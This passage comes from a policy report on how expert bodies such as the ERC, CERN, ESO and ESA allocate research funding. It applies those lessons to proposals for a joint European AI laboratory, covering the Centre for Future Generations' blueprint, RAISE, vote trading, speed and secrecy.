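The shorter presidency attracted the most public criticism. In Science|Business' *Experts defend ERC from Commission overreach in FP10*, the economist Daniel Gros saw no reason to shorten the mandate at a fund for long-term research, and thought doing so was the worst way to make the ERC more responsive to concerns about competitiveness. A President who needs the Commission's approval again after two years also has a reason to please it.

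The present law creates a similar but weaker incentive. Maria Leptin, the current President, took office in 2021, and in October 2025 the Commission extended her term by two years. She still criticised the proposal, but she could not be reappointed again and so had little to lose.

The clause on corporate policies could have mattered more. The Commission could still have overruled the scientists only for a breach of the Decision, but the clause would have made respect for the Commission's own policies one of the Decision's requirements. Commission guidance requires applicants to declare any use of AI in writing their proposals, but the Scientific Council decided in October 2025 not to require this, according to the minutes of the European Research Council's *101st plenary meeting* (2025). The clause would have given the Commission an argument for intervening, though it is unclear whether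 such guidance would have counted as a corporate policy.

Ehler called the plan "an unnecessary attack" on the ERC's autonomy, according to Science|Business. That was a little strong, since the Commission had kept the clause on full authority and the ERC's own staff found that the proposal preserved most features of its mission and governance. The Commission also wanted to double the ERC's budget to 32 billion euros over seven years, as Science|Business' *ERC updates its scientific council amid Horizon Europe negotiations* reported.

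The Commission soon gave way on the presidency. In March 2026 Manuel Aleixo, an adviser to the research commissioner, said the two-year term was a signal to start a discussion and "not an essential part" of the plan, according to Science|Business' *Proposal to cut mandate of European Research Council chief*. He argued that shorter terms would give more scientists a chance at the job. Leptin replied that after two years she had only begun to know the people on her floor. Aleixo's argument would equally justify a single four-year term, like those on CERN's Scientific Policy Committee.

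### Where the text stands

The member states had objected to the corporate policies clause by October 2025. Ireland, in written comments to the Council of the European Union, called the ERC's independence "critically important for its success". Governments do not control the ERC, but they defended it, probably because they preferred to have scientists in charge rather than the Commission.

Ministers have the final decision on these clauses. The proposal falls under the consultation procedure (Repasi, 2026, *Draft report on the proposal for a Council decision*, title page), so Parliament gives an opinion but cannot block the text. René Repasi, who prepared the Parliament's position, told Science|Business in its *Q&A* that he wanted to go beyond the existing law and give the ERC a stronger role.

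The Parliament's research committee adopted Repasi's report by 66 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. Innovation Post's *Horizon Europe 2028–2034* dates the vote to 10 November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation*, the committee warned against any erosion of the ERC's independence. The full Parliament still had to approve the position.

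The budget, which ministers had left out of their June text, was much less settled. The Commission had asked for 175 billion euros for the whole of Horizon Europe and the Parliament's committee wanted 200 billion, but in October the Irish presidency of the Council suggested 158.2 billion, as Times Higher Education's *Proposed Horizon Europe cuts will 'endanger' EU's competitiveness* reported. The clauses on independence do not protect the ERC from this kind of decision. Leptin has pointed out that the size of its grants has not changed in nearly twenty years, despite inflation.

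Politicians can also influence the ERC by adding money. On 3 December 2026 von der Leyen announced another 700 million euros for it under Choose Europe for Science, an initiative to attract researchers from abroad, according to The Brussels Times' *EU triples research funding to €1.85b as global scientists flock to EU*. Part of the money supports scientists who move to Europe, which is a political aim, but applicants still choose their own subjects.

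### Who wins the grants

Because excellence is the only criterion, the ERC has no national quotas and nothing like ESA's rule on sharing out contracts. As a result, the 2026 Starting Grants, for researchers setting up their first teams, were spread unevenly. *EU Starting Grants reshape research with €705m for early-career scientists*, in The Brussels Times, reported 421 awards, including 89 to institutions in Germany, 38 in France, 36 in Switzerland and 33 in the Netherlands. These four rich countries will host nearly half of the projects. Switzerland takes part as an associated country and has about nine million people, but it won almost as many grants as France, which has nearly seventy million. The host institutions are in 25 countries including Switzerland, so at least three of the Union's 27 members won none.

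Researchers from countries with fewer strong institutions can still win grants by working elsewhere. Fifty of the winners are Italian, but Italy is not among the four leading hosts, so at least seventeen of them will work abroad. An Italian minister may see this as a loss as well as a success, since the grant, the jobs and often the scientist go to another country.

The Union deals with this mostly through a separate part of Horizon Europe, which pays for research in countries that win little funding. This lets the ERC ignore geography while poorer members still get support. The Scientific Council also has a working group on wider participation, which was still collecting data and proposals in October 2025. If the group recommended reserved places, they would conflict with the rule on excellence.

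Governments have little say over subjects either, and cannot ask the ERC for more work on batteries or less on medieval history. Weinberg would have objected that nobody outside science weighs the fields against one another. The main exception is ethical, since the governments' committee must approve any project that uses human embryos or embryonic stem cells, including those funded by the ERC.

### What governments learn

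The Scientific Council reports to the Commission, which reports to the governments. The Commission must regularly inform and consult the committee of national representatives about the ERC, and give it detailed information and statistics on each competition. The committee also sees the work programme before the Commission adopts it. The Scientific Council publishes minutes of its meetings, but they are brief and some sessions are private.

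The ministers' 2026 text restores the duty to inform and consult. It would also require the Commission to give governments the information to follow each proposal from submission to the end of the project, and to pass on what the Scientific Council tells it about research trends. Governments seem willing to give up control over the choice of projects as long as they can see what happens to those projects.

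### Small, numerous and open grants

A Starting Grant is worth about 1.7 million euros on average, so no government loses much if the reviewers make a mistake. With 421 awards in one round, mistakes and national disappointments are also spread widely, and unsuccessful researchers can apply again. Even the ERC's larger awards are small compared with the cost of a telescope. EUbusiness' *EU awards €500 million to 48 teams tackling major scientific challenges* (2026) reports grants that average a little over 10 million euros.

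In most of Horizon Europe, the governments' committee has to approve individual grants of 2.5 million euros or more. The law exempts ERC grants of any size from this, which also helps keep the ERC independent.

Openness also brings the ERC far more applications than it can fund. It funded only 8.8 per cent of the 4,807 applications for the 2026 Starting Grants, and the next call drew 7,710. When so few applications succeed, luck probably matters a great deal, as it does at ESO, although ERC panels may be more or less consistent than ESO's. The Scientific Council has been considering ways to limit the number of applications.

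The ERC's openness could also become harder to maintain after 2027, because the Commission wants to drop the rule that Horizon Europe may fund only civilian research. ERC staff told the Scientific Council that several aspects of this change were unclear.

Some people want to extend the model to larger, directed projects. Manuel Heitor, who chaired an expert group on the programme, called the ERC a "clear example" of how to govern the rest of Horizon Europe, according to Science|Business. He credited its impact largely to its autonomy, which is hard to prove because the ERC selects people who were likely to do well anyway. His group proposed new councils with independent boards to steer collaborative research, in which teams from several countries work on topics the Union has chosen. The Commission did not take up the proposal. In November 2026 the Parliament's committee proposed a council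 of at least thirty experts for the same purpose, but it could only advise and help draft calls.

Ministers have kept even more control over big facilities. Under their June 2026 text, the Union may help pay for a new world-class research infrastructure only if member states have already made a strong political and financial commitment to it.

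## Expert boards in proposals for a joint AI laboratory

The European Research Council's scientists choose among thousands of small proposals, while ministers decide on big facilities. A joint AI laboratory, which several governments would own and fund to develop advanced AI systems, would need both kinds of decision. Governments would have to buy very large computers together, and someone would have to divide the computers' time among competing lines of research. Supporters usually call such a laboratory a "CERN for AI", though they disagree about how much of CERN it should copy.

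Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea in 2024, when she promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN had done. The same year, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues argued in *CERN for AI* that advanced AI had become too expensive for any single European government or company. They estimated that a competitive laboratory would need 30 to 35 billion euros over its first three years, about twice the estimated cost of the first stage of CERN's next collider.

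### The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank that published this estimate, followed it with a plan for the laboratory itself. *Building CERN for AI* calls for the laboratory to work on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can handle many different tasks, and to make it reliable enough for hospitals and manufacturers to trust. The laboratory would fund many ambitious programmes and expect most of them to fail. The plan suggests that the effort would still be worthwhile if only about 10 per cent met their goals.

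Foundational programmes would study how AI models work inside and how to guarantee their behaviour. Other programmes would build large models with the resulting methods, develop applications in areas such as cybersecurity, and design chips and sensors. The laboratory's leaders could divide resources among these areas as they liked, provided that at least 25 per cent of spending on computing and staff went to foundational work. The Centre fears that money would otherwise shift to work that produces quick results.

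Each programme would have a director with wide freedom to hire partners and award grants. The Centre borrowed this arrangement from ARPA, the American defence research agency, and ARIA, a British agency modelled on it. A new director would spend three months refining the plan with a panel of experts, and the laboratory's leaders would then decide whether to go ahead. Programmes would last five to seven years. Universities and companies across Europe would do most of the open work, while in-house teams would handle anything with possible military or criminal uses.

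Four kinds of board would surround the leadership:

| Body | Members | Who chooses them | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member Representative Board | One political representative per country, and perhaps one from the European Commission to break ties | Each country nominates one, whom a supermajority must approve | Appoints and can replace the Executive Director; sets membership terms; approves major decisions on scaling and release |
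| Mission Alignment Board | Independent experts | The Member Representative Board at first; members then propose their successors for its approval | Audits the laboratory; drafts a plan for changing its governance; advises on the first programmes |
| Scaling and Deployment Board | Independent experts | The Member Representative Board | Advises on building larger models and releasing them; helps write the safety rules and audits compliance |
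| Programme panels | Independent experts, one panel per programme | The Director of Research | Recommend whether to approve a programme and evaluate it later |

The Centre deliberately proposed filling the governing board with politicians. It argues that AI is becoming a political and geopolitical matter, and that a board that only looked neutral would invite hidden influence. Companies could advise but not govern. The representatives would receive quarterly reports and stay out of daily operations. The expert boards would report directly to the representatives, who would then not depend on the laboratory's staff for advice.

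### Who would choose the research?

Under the blueprint, the member countries would have "ultimate control" but little direct say over the research agenda. The Member Representative Board's listed duties do not include approving programmes or the annual budget, both of which CERN's Council votes on. Governments that disliked the choice of research could replace the Executive Director, but that would be a drastic response to a disagreement about priorities.

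The proposal has good reason to keep governments at a distance, since countries with influence over programme funding might favour their own industries. It cites the European Space Agency as a model because the agency's Council sets strategy and its Director General runs the agency. But ESA's member states also vote on each science mission, and they cancelled Eddington, so governments have more power over individual projects there than they would at the Centre.

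The voting rules could reintroduce national interests. Votes on the governing board would partly depend on how much each country invested, and the Centre suggests that countries hosting a computing centre might pay extra, so hosts could gain more votes. EMBL and CERN give each state one vote regardless of how much it pays.

Experts would have the clearest influence over how powerful a model the laboratory builds and who gets access to it. The Centre expects the laboratory to publish its early models openly, license riskier ones to vetted companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on each step, but politicians would make the major decisions.

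Nobody would have a comparable role in choosing research. The Mission Alignment Board would advise the Director of Research on the initial selection of programmes, but the blueprint gives it no part in later selections. The board might find through its audits that the portfolio had become unbalanced, and it could presumably check whether foundational work was getting its 25 per cent. Each programme panel would look at only one programme, and would recommend approval of plans it had just spent three months helping to improve. The laboratory would have no equivalent of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which regularly advises governments on the whole programme.

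The plan leaves several other matters vague:

- The Centre does not give the size of either expert board or the length of members' terms.
- It does not define which scaling decisions are significant enough to need the politicians' approval.
- Parts of the Mission Alignment Board's audits would be public, but the Centre does not specify who would decide which parts.
- Neither the governing board nor the leadership would have to explain why it had rejected advice.

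The proposal is also inconsistent about who must approve the governance plan, which would set out in advance when the laboratory should tighten its own oversight, for example if its models became dangerous. In one place the plan needs the consent of both the Member Representative Board and the Executive Director, and in another the governing board has the final word. Under the first version, a director could veto stricter supervision of the director's own work.

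The Centre describes its design as a starting point after five months of research, and notes that few people specialise in designing institutions for advanced AI.

### What Europe's laboratories asked for

In June 2025 four of Europe's shared laboratories (CERN, EMBL, ESO and the Institut Laue-Langevin, which runs a neutron source in Grenoble) sent the Commission a joint proposal in answer to a public consultation on AI in science. *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025) recommends a high-level AI Research Council and a small number of Centres of Excellence. The Council would set the strategic direction and oversee its implementation, and the centres would develop a focused research programme with existing networks of AI researchers.

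The laboratories' proposal would sensibly have scientists agree on common ethical and legal rules, then ask whether AI is the best way to answer a particular scientific question, and only then build a tool for it. The second step would be a useful check on a programme whose funders want AI used.

The paper offers the laboratories' governance models as a foundation for European AI research, but it does not specify who would appoint the AI Research Council, how many members it would have or whether governments would vote in it. CERN, EMBL and ESO differ on these questions, so their shared experience cannot settle them.

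The four organisations also had an interest in the answer. They suggest that large European research organisations such as their own could host some of the centres and help share out computing time fairly among the sciences. They may well be the best hosts, since they already run large facilities for thousands of visiting researchers. But Weinberg's complaint about panels that act as both judge and plaintiff applies to this proposal as much as to the oceanographers he had in mind.

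### RAISE in late 2026

The European Commission chose something looser than either proposal. It launched a pilot of the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. The Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) calls RAISE a "virtual institute". RAISE covers both research on AI and the use of AI in other sciences, and has no laboratory of its own.

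In 2024, the Commission's scientific advisers had already recommended a facility for AI in science with sites across the continent, Science Business reported. Nicole Grobert, who chaired the advisers, said this would bring every part of Europe on board. A Commission source said another reason was that member states would find it hard to agree on a single location for something as sensitive as AI. The partners in the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope, had the same difficulty.

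RAISE is also much smaller than the Centre's plan. InfoCom's *Νέα ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για την επιτάχυνση των επιστημονικών ανακαλύψεων μέσω ΤΝ* (2025), a Greek report on the launch, gives the pilot's budget as 107 million euros, of which 75 million is for training and attracting researchers. Horizon Europe will pay another 600 million for time on planned "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres. The pilot's budget and the computing money together are about a fortieth of what the Centre wanted for three years.

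Several groups are shaping the research agenda at once. One is SCIANCE, a project that held its first meeting in January 2026. According to OpenAIRE's *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026), it will draw up a research agenda from the bottom up with scientific organisations in five areas, from physics to the humanities. It will also test how a RAISE secretariat might work.

In June 2026 the Commission invited scientists to apply by 4 September for a separate High-Level Academic Advisory Board (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026). The board is to have 10 to 15 leading academics (Global Young Academy, *The European Commission is looking for AI experts*), who will recommend research priorities, benchmarks and governance structures (Digital Watch's *European Commission opens applications for RAISE AI research advisory board* gives the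 full remit). They will therefore be able to suggest what powers scientists should have in a permanent RAISE. However, SCIANCE had already been working on research priorities for months before the board's applications closed.

RAISE's advisory board has none of the legal protection that the ERC's Scientific Council has. It can make recommendations, but the Commission does not have to follow them.

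Member states have a less prominent role in RAISE than they would have in a laboratory they owned. The Commission set up a coordination platform for them under the European Research Area, the framework in which the Union and its members align their research policies. According to Il Denaro's *IA*, an Italian report, the Commission has left the larger questions of long-term governance and shared resources to the next EU budget, which starts in 2028, and will work them out with governments, researchers and companies.

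Companies have also begun to contribute. At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, the Commission opened a scheme for donors to pledge models, computing time, data and money. The first donors included Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Donors must show lasting support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review the scheme every year. Mistral and CERN also announced a partnership to build what they describe as the largest foundation model in physics, a general model that researchers can adapt to many tasks.

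The donors do not choose which researchers benefit. In Google's case, the Commission will select them from scientists whom RAISE already funds, according to *Google KI für europäische Forscher verfügbar* in the Austrian magazine *trend*. But researchers tend to ask questions that their tools can answer, and Google will supply AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. A firm can therefore influence the research agenda without a seat on any board.

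The Centre for Future Generations had wanted RAISE to become the research arm of its proposed laboratory. In its *Response to the call for evidence*, it asked for an institute independent of the Commission, with a central site, its own research teams and a more flexible legal form. It also wanted RAISE's board to select the programmes that apply AI to social problems, whereas its January blueprint had given the laboratory's leaders the power to approve programmes. The change suggests that the Centre had not settled who should choose, though it may only have been less precise in a short submission.

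### A coalition that includes companies

Other supporters think a purely European laboratory would be too narrow. The Centre itself would admit Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founders. Later members could join fully or partially. Partial members would help fund the laboratory but see only its less sensitive work, not its most important research.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, sketches a more ambitious proposal. A small but growing coalition of companies and countries would together design very secure chips and data centres and speed up research on AI safety. The members would agree on a plan for safely developing AI well beyond human intelligence, carry it out, and distribute versions of the results. Brundage offered the sketch to start a discussion and did not try to defend it in full.

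In this version, the most important scientific choice would be the scaling plan, which the members would have to agree on together. Companies would be partners in the project, whereas under the Centre's blueprint they would only advise. As partners, they would bring expertise and computers that a coalition of governments would otherwise have to build up from very little. But they would also have a commercial interest in how fast the plan moved, and the experts able to judge the plan would often work for them or hope to. The proposals are not entirely independent, since the Centre thanks Brundage, among others, for comments on its blueprint.

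### Is CERN a good model?

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, set out most of the case against a CERN for AI in an essay from about 2024. Its authors gave several reasons for doubt:

- Large scientific projects often run late and over budget. Building the Large Hadron Collider took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade.
- CERN studies pure science, but the safety of AI also depends on values and on how people use it, so some risks appear only after release.
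- The best AI systems belong to companies, which could withhold information from a public laboratory or come to dominate it.
- Most leading AI companies are in the United States and China, whose rivalry makes a shared institution harder to found than it was after the Second World War.

They also answered some of these objections. A laboratory can add AI chips in stages, so it could grow faster than a collider. CERN's rules offer some protection against capture, because each state has one vote and sends two delegates, one representing its government and one its scientists. The authors argue that this mix of delegates insulates CERN from special interests and stops any single state from abusing its position.

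CERN's voting rules protect better against a dominant state than against a dominant company. A firm that supplied the models, or employed the people who understood them, would not need votes to dominate the laboratory. CERN's rules on delegates also did not keep professional interests out of the dispute over LEP. The essay seems to recognise this problem, since it also calls for vigilant governance to keep commercial interests from taking over.

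The supporters' fullest reply is *The European Commission is playing with words*, by Hoos and Irgens, two directors of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. It lists six reasons for CERN's success. CERN rests on a treaty, is independent of industry and of any one government, has both scientific and political delegates, and receives stable long-term funding. It also gathers people in one place and sends them home with new skills. Hoos and Irgens conclude that RAISE and the gigafactories have almost none of these features.

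Their criticism of RAISE is fair, but their description of CERN is a little idealised. They stress that CERN takes only public money, yet private donors have pledged money towards its next collider. They also leave the Scientific Policy Committee out of their six reasons, although CERN's treaty, which they admire, requires one. They rely instead on the scientists among the delegates, who represent their countries.

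The Centre shares their enthusiasm for CERN but rejects a treaty because negotiating one would take years. It prefers a Joint Undertaking, a form that EU law provides for research partnerships between public bodies and companies. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. Speed matters a lot because AI chips last about four years on average. But a Joint Undertaking's expert boards would depend on EU legislation, as the ERC's Scientific Council does, and would be easier to weaken because legislation is easier to change than a treaty.

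A government that worries more about falling behind will therefore probably prefer the quicker legal form, while one that worries more about political pressure on the laboratory's research has more reason to wait for a treaty.

### Expert bodies that already advise on AI

The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI without founding a laboratory. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025 to do for AI roughly what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. Secretary-General António Guterres announced a list of forty names the following February, according to *UN assembles first global AI panel, tapping Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an AFP report in Malay Mail. The list includes Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

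More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN's scientific panel on artificial intelligence. The United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* reports that three UN bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, reviewed them, and that the General Assembly then appointed forty for three years. Secretary-General Guterres had sent the Assembly exactly as many names as there were seats, so governments could in practice only accept or refuse his list. CERN's Selection Committee limits the CERN Council's choice in much the same way.

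Members serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and employers. Two of them nevertheless work for companies that develop AI, Joelle Barral at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft. Excluding such people would have removed much of the panel's knowledge of current systems. The risk of a conflict of interest is also smaller than it would be in a laboratory, because the panel assesses evidence and does not allocate research funding.

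The European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of sixty independent experts to advise its AI Office and national authorities on enforcing the EU's AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The experts serve for two years and advise on matters including how to evaluate general-purpose models and which ones pose risks to society as a whole. A separate Advisory Forum includes companies and civil society groups. A joint laboratory could easily copy this separation, which lets industry speak openly for its interests without sitting among the independent experts.

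Researchers have also agreed on priorities without being appointed by governments. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which grew out of an April 2025 conference and had more than a hundred contributors from eleven countries, divides safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. This list could serve as a first draft of a shared laboratory's agenda, much as physicists' submissions contribute to the European Strategy for Particle Physics. But the contributors did not have to decide how much funding each subject should receive, which is usually the point on which agreement fails.

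In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would oversee major releases together with the full board and could delay one until its safety concerns were met. The other bodies lack this power. The Centre's Scaling and Deployment Board, for example, could only advise politicians to hold a model back. However, the members of OpenAI's committee sit on the company's board, so they are not outside advisers. Their power also applies only once a model is nearly ready, and it does not let them choose what the company's researchers study.

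## What the cases share and how an AI laboratory would differ

The expert bodies that advise on AI today assess evidence, suggest priorities or review releases. None of them divides a large budget among rival research projects, as experts in a joint AI laboratory would have to. The closest precedents are in physics, astronomy and basic research.

| Case | Who chose the advisers | Did the advice bind? | Did delegates attend? | What the governments did |
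|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure of LEP, CERN, 2000 | CERN's Council | No | Today's rules admit them to presentations but not to the closed assessment | Let the planned closure stand after the advisers split |
| Next collider, CERN, 2026 | CERN's Council | No | The Council's President joined the drafting week | Endorsed the experts' choice unanimously, without committing money |
| Site of the ELT, ESO, 2010 | ESO | No | They heard the conclusions afterwards | Followed the advice and turned down Spain's offer |
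| Site of the SKA, 2012 | The SKA project, from outside the bidding countries | No | Some funding officials observed most meetings | Divided the telescope between both bidders |
| ESA science missions | ESA's Director-General | No | They meet separately, about two weeks later or more | Chose JUICE as advised in 2012, but had cancelled Eddington for lack of money in 2003 |
| ERC grants | The European Commission, after a search by scientists | Mostly yes | They see the programme before the Commission adopts it | Defended the scientists' powers in 2026 |

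### When governments followed the advice

Only the ERC's scientists have powers that governments cannot override without changing the law. Governments were free to reject the advice on the next collider, the ELT's site and JUICE, but they followed it. They departed from a clear recommendation only on the SKA. Whether the advice was legally binding therefore explains little of the difference between the cases.

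Agreement among the experts helped because it gave delegates a single proposal to accept. CERN's delegates had no such proposal in 2000 and kept the existing plan. But the SKA's committee was unanimous, and governments still did not follow its advice. It had found both sites suitable, with a narrow margin between them, so governments that wanted to keep both hosts could divide the telescope much more easily than if it had judged one site unfit.

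Most of the advice that governments followed also came after they had settled the budget, as with ESA's missions, ERC grants and ESO's telescope time. The ELT is an exception, since ESO's Council chose the site two years before it voted on construction. It is too early to tell whether the next collider will fit the pattern. According to *Regrouping for success* (Fountas, 2026), the European Commission's draft long-term budget includes 3 billion euros for it. With the private pledges, that would cover about a quarter of the cost of the first stage.

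A fixed budget may only move the bargaining to an earlier stage. Hegde (2008), in *Political influence behind the veil of peer review*, studied American medical research, where scientists review each grant and Congress does not reserve money for particular institutions. He argued that legislators instead support the research fields most likely to benefit institutions in their own constituencies. Hannum (2016), in *A Replication of "Political Influence behind the Veil of Peer Review"*, re-examined the evidence and questioned this finding, so it is unclear how much of this happens. Members of an AI laboratory could likewise argue for a larger share for robotics or chip design because their own firms are strong in those fields.

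The third condition is that none of the projects had much military or commercial value. CERN's convention even rules out work for military purposes. The cases therefore cannot show what governments would do if a project had much more of either. The SKA is only a hint, since its advice failed when two members had already spent heavily on their own sites.

The record probably also overstates the committees' influence. Advisers know roughly what governments will pay for, and they may leave out what has no chance. Delegates who approve a list drawn up this way are following advice that already takes account of their wishes. In 2012, ESA's scientists knew which mission fitted the budget before they recommended it.

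Custom protects peer review only weakly once a government wants something different. The National Institutes of Health had relied on outside reviewers for decades when, in August 2025, President Trump ordered that senior officials should not "routinely defer" to them. According to Truthout's *Political appointees given greater power to fund or block NIH research*, the institutes' director then told staff that political priorities could override reviewers' scores. Two documents issued within about a week changed the practice. The ERC's legal basis offers more protection.

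### An invented example of vote trading

In an invented example, five states own an AI laboratory with enough computing time for four projects of equal size. Experts score seven proposals: A gets 9, B and C get 8 each, D gets 7, E gets 4, F gets 3 and G gets 2.

Each state gains a fifth of the total score of the funded projects, because all the members share the results. It also gains 5 if the laboratory funds its favourite project, perhaps because its own institutes would do the work. The favourites of states 1 to 5 are A, B, E, F and G, in that order. No state favours C or D.

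| State | Favourite | Experts' list (A, B, C, D) | Traded list (A, E, F, G) | Compromise (A, B, C, E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 11.4 | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| 2 | B | 11.4 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| 3 | E | 6.4 | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| 4 | F | 6.4 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| 5 | G | 6.4 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| **Total score of the projects** | | **32** | **18** | **29** |
| **Total gain of the five states** | | **42** | **38** | **44** |

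The experts choose A to D. If the council votes on projects one by one, states 3, 4 and 5 can form a majority of three out of five by promising to support each other's favourites. They add A because it is the best proposal left. The total score falls from 32 to 18, but each of the three states gains 8.6 instead of 6.4. State 2 bears most of the loss.

The harm this does depends on the size of the bonus for a favourite. The three states profit from the trade whenever the bonus is above 2.8, but the five states together profit only when it is above 7. Between those figures, a majority has a reason to trade even though the members as a group lose. ESA's rule on sharing out contracts works partly by reducing this bonus.

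If national benefits count, replacing D with E improves on the experts' list. The swap lowers the score by 3 points, but state 3 gets its favourite and the five states together gain 44. By Weinberg's criteria, governments should decide whether the exchange is worthwhile.

States 1 and 2 could use this compromise to break up the trade, because state 3 would get 10.8 by changing sides. The compromise beats the traded list by three votes to two. But the experts' list beats the compromise by four to one, and the traded list beats the experts' list by three to two. Each list loses to one of the others, so the result depends on the order in which the council votes on them, which gives whoever draws up the agenda a great deal of power.

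The economists Casella and Macé write that vote trading is well documented among member states of international organisations, as it is in the US Congress. Their review of the theory, *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (2020), concludes that it is typically inefficient. In a well-known example from Riker and Brams (1973), three voters decide on six proposals. Without trading, all six pass and each voter gains 2. But each pair of voters has a reason to swap votes so that two proposals fail, because each of them gains 2 more while the third voter loses 6. After three swaps all six proposals have failed. Each voter has gained 4 from their own two trades and lost 6 from the other pair's, and so ends with 0 instead of 2.

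Defenders of vote trading point out that it lets voters give way on minor matters to win on the one they care about most. The review finds that voters can get some of this benefit without making deals, by dividing a fixed number of votes among several decisions. For example, a council could give each state ten votes a year and let it use eight of them on a single project. Theory and experiments on such schemes are encouraging, but they come from simpler settings than a council of governments.

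### What happens if the council refuses

The simplest defence against the trade is to let the council only accept or refuse the experts' list as a whole. The result then depends on which programme applies if the council refuses, as it did when CERN closed LEP.

Suppose that refusing the experts' list means funding a set of older projects, which have a total score of 20 and include no state's favourite. Each state would then get 4. The list gives every state at least 6.4, so it passes unanimously. Now suppose E, F and G are already running and would continue after a refusal. States 3, 4 and 5 would each get at least 6.8 by refusing, even if the laboratory funded nothing else and left a quarter of its computing time unused, so they vote no and the list fails by three to two.

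Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out the general theory in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, mainly with American school budgets in mind. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, which local voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the law sets the spending. The worse that fallback is for the voters, the larger the budget the official can get them to approve. Voters could be better off if the official could raise some tax without asking them, because they would no longer face the threat of a school with no money.

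A scientific committee would gain the same kind of power. With the default worth 20, the experts in the invented laboratory could also pass C, D, E and F, perhaps because E and F were in their own fields. That list scores only 22, but it would still give every state more than 4. If the default were worth 30, states 1, 2 and 5 would refuse that list, while the best list would still pass. A reasonable default therefore protects governments from a self-interested committee.

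Romer and Rosenthal modelled a single vote, with no deals between voters and an official who knew what the voters wanted. Delegates who meet every few months can refuse a list and wait for a better one. Even so, CERN's decision on its next collider is close to their model. Some member states have asked for an analysis of the options. According to Fountas, the management will prepare one on paper, but the Council did not support developing alternatives in parallel. In 2028 delegates will probably have to choose between one design, perhaps scaled down, and no approved successor to the LHC.

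An AI laboratory could avoid much of the difficulty of closing projects by giving every project an end date. If E, F and G stopped after a fixed term unless the experts chose them again, their sponsors could not keep them going by refusing to close them. Good long-term work would have to compete repeatedly, but the laboratory could reduce this problem by setting longer terms for foundational research.

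### Speed

AI companies overtake each other much more often than scientific committees meet. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the group's index of overall performance for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. Committees at the shared laboratories meet two to four times a year, so the leading model would typically change two to four times between meetings.

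This matters less for some of the work. A change of leader means that a company has released a better product, but a programme on verifying the behaviour of AI models could remain useful through dozens of releases. The problem is serious for a laboratory that tries to build leading models itself, because a plan to match today's best system could be out of date before the committee next meets.

The committee could fix the shares for broad lines of research once a year and let the director reassign a limited amount of computing time between meetings. In the invented laboratory, the experts might choose three projects and leave the fourth to the director. If the director made the worst possible choice, the total score would be 27 instead of 32. The members would risk losing those 5 points in exchange for a faster decision, and they would learn of the choice only afterward.

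The Centre for Future Generations proposes an even faster process. Once its programme directors had passed their three-month opening review, no outsider would assess them again until an agreed checkpoint. Three months is nearly twice the median time a model stays in the lead, so even this design is slow by the industry's standards. It also relies heavily on the first judgement being right, and ESO's experience suggests that panels are rather poor at telling excellent proposals from good ones.

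### Secrecy

Outsiders can usually check the work of a physics or astronomy laboratory, and its reviewers can discuss the science with colleagues. A joint AI laboratory would need to keep some work secret, partly to protect it from spies and rival companies. The Centre for Future Generations proposes putting the laboratory's in-house projects in an upper security tier, where partners' access would depend on their clearance.

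Secrecy would also give states more to gain from hosting, because sensitive work would need a central facility. As more research moved into the upper tier, the host country would have more jobs and knowledge, and its bonus in the vote-trading example would grow.

Cleared reviewers could assess the secret projects. But national security services decide who gets clearance, so governments would gain an influence over appointments that the rules on personal membership are meant to prevent. A service could refuse an awkward scientist without giving a reason. Requiring clearance would also shrink the pool of reviewers, and smaller panels rank proposals less consistently. The laboratory could reduce these problems if several states recognised each other's clearances and refused candidates could appeal to a body outside their own government.

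Delayed publication would help too. Since January 2026 the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If that holds, much of what a committee knew about the state of the art would be of little use to rivals within a year, and the laboratory could then publish the scores and the reasons for them. But this gap measures what models can do, not how quickly secret methods leak. Some details would have to stay secret for much longer, especially the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

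### Results that are dangerous in themselves

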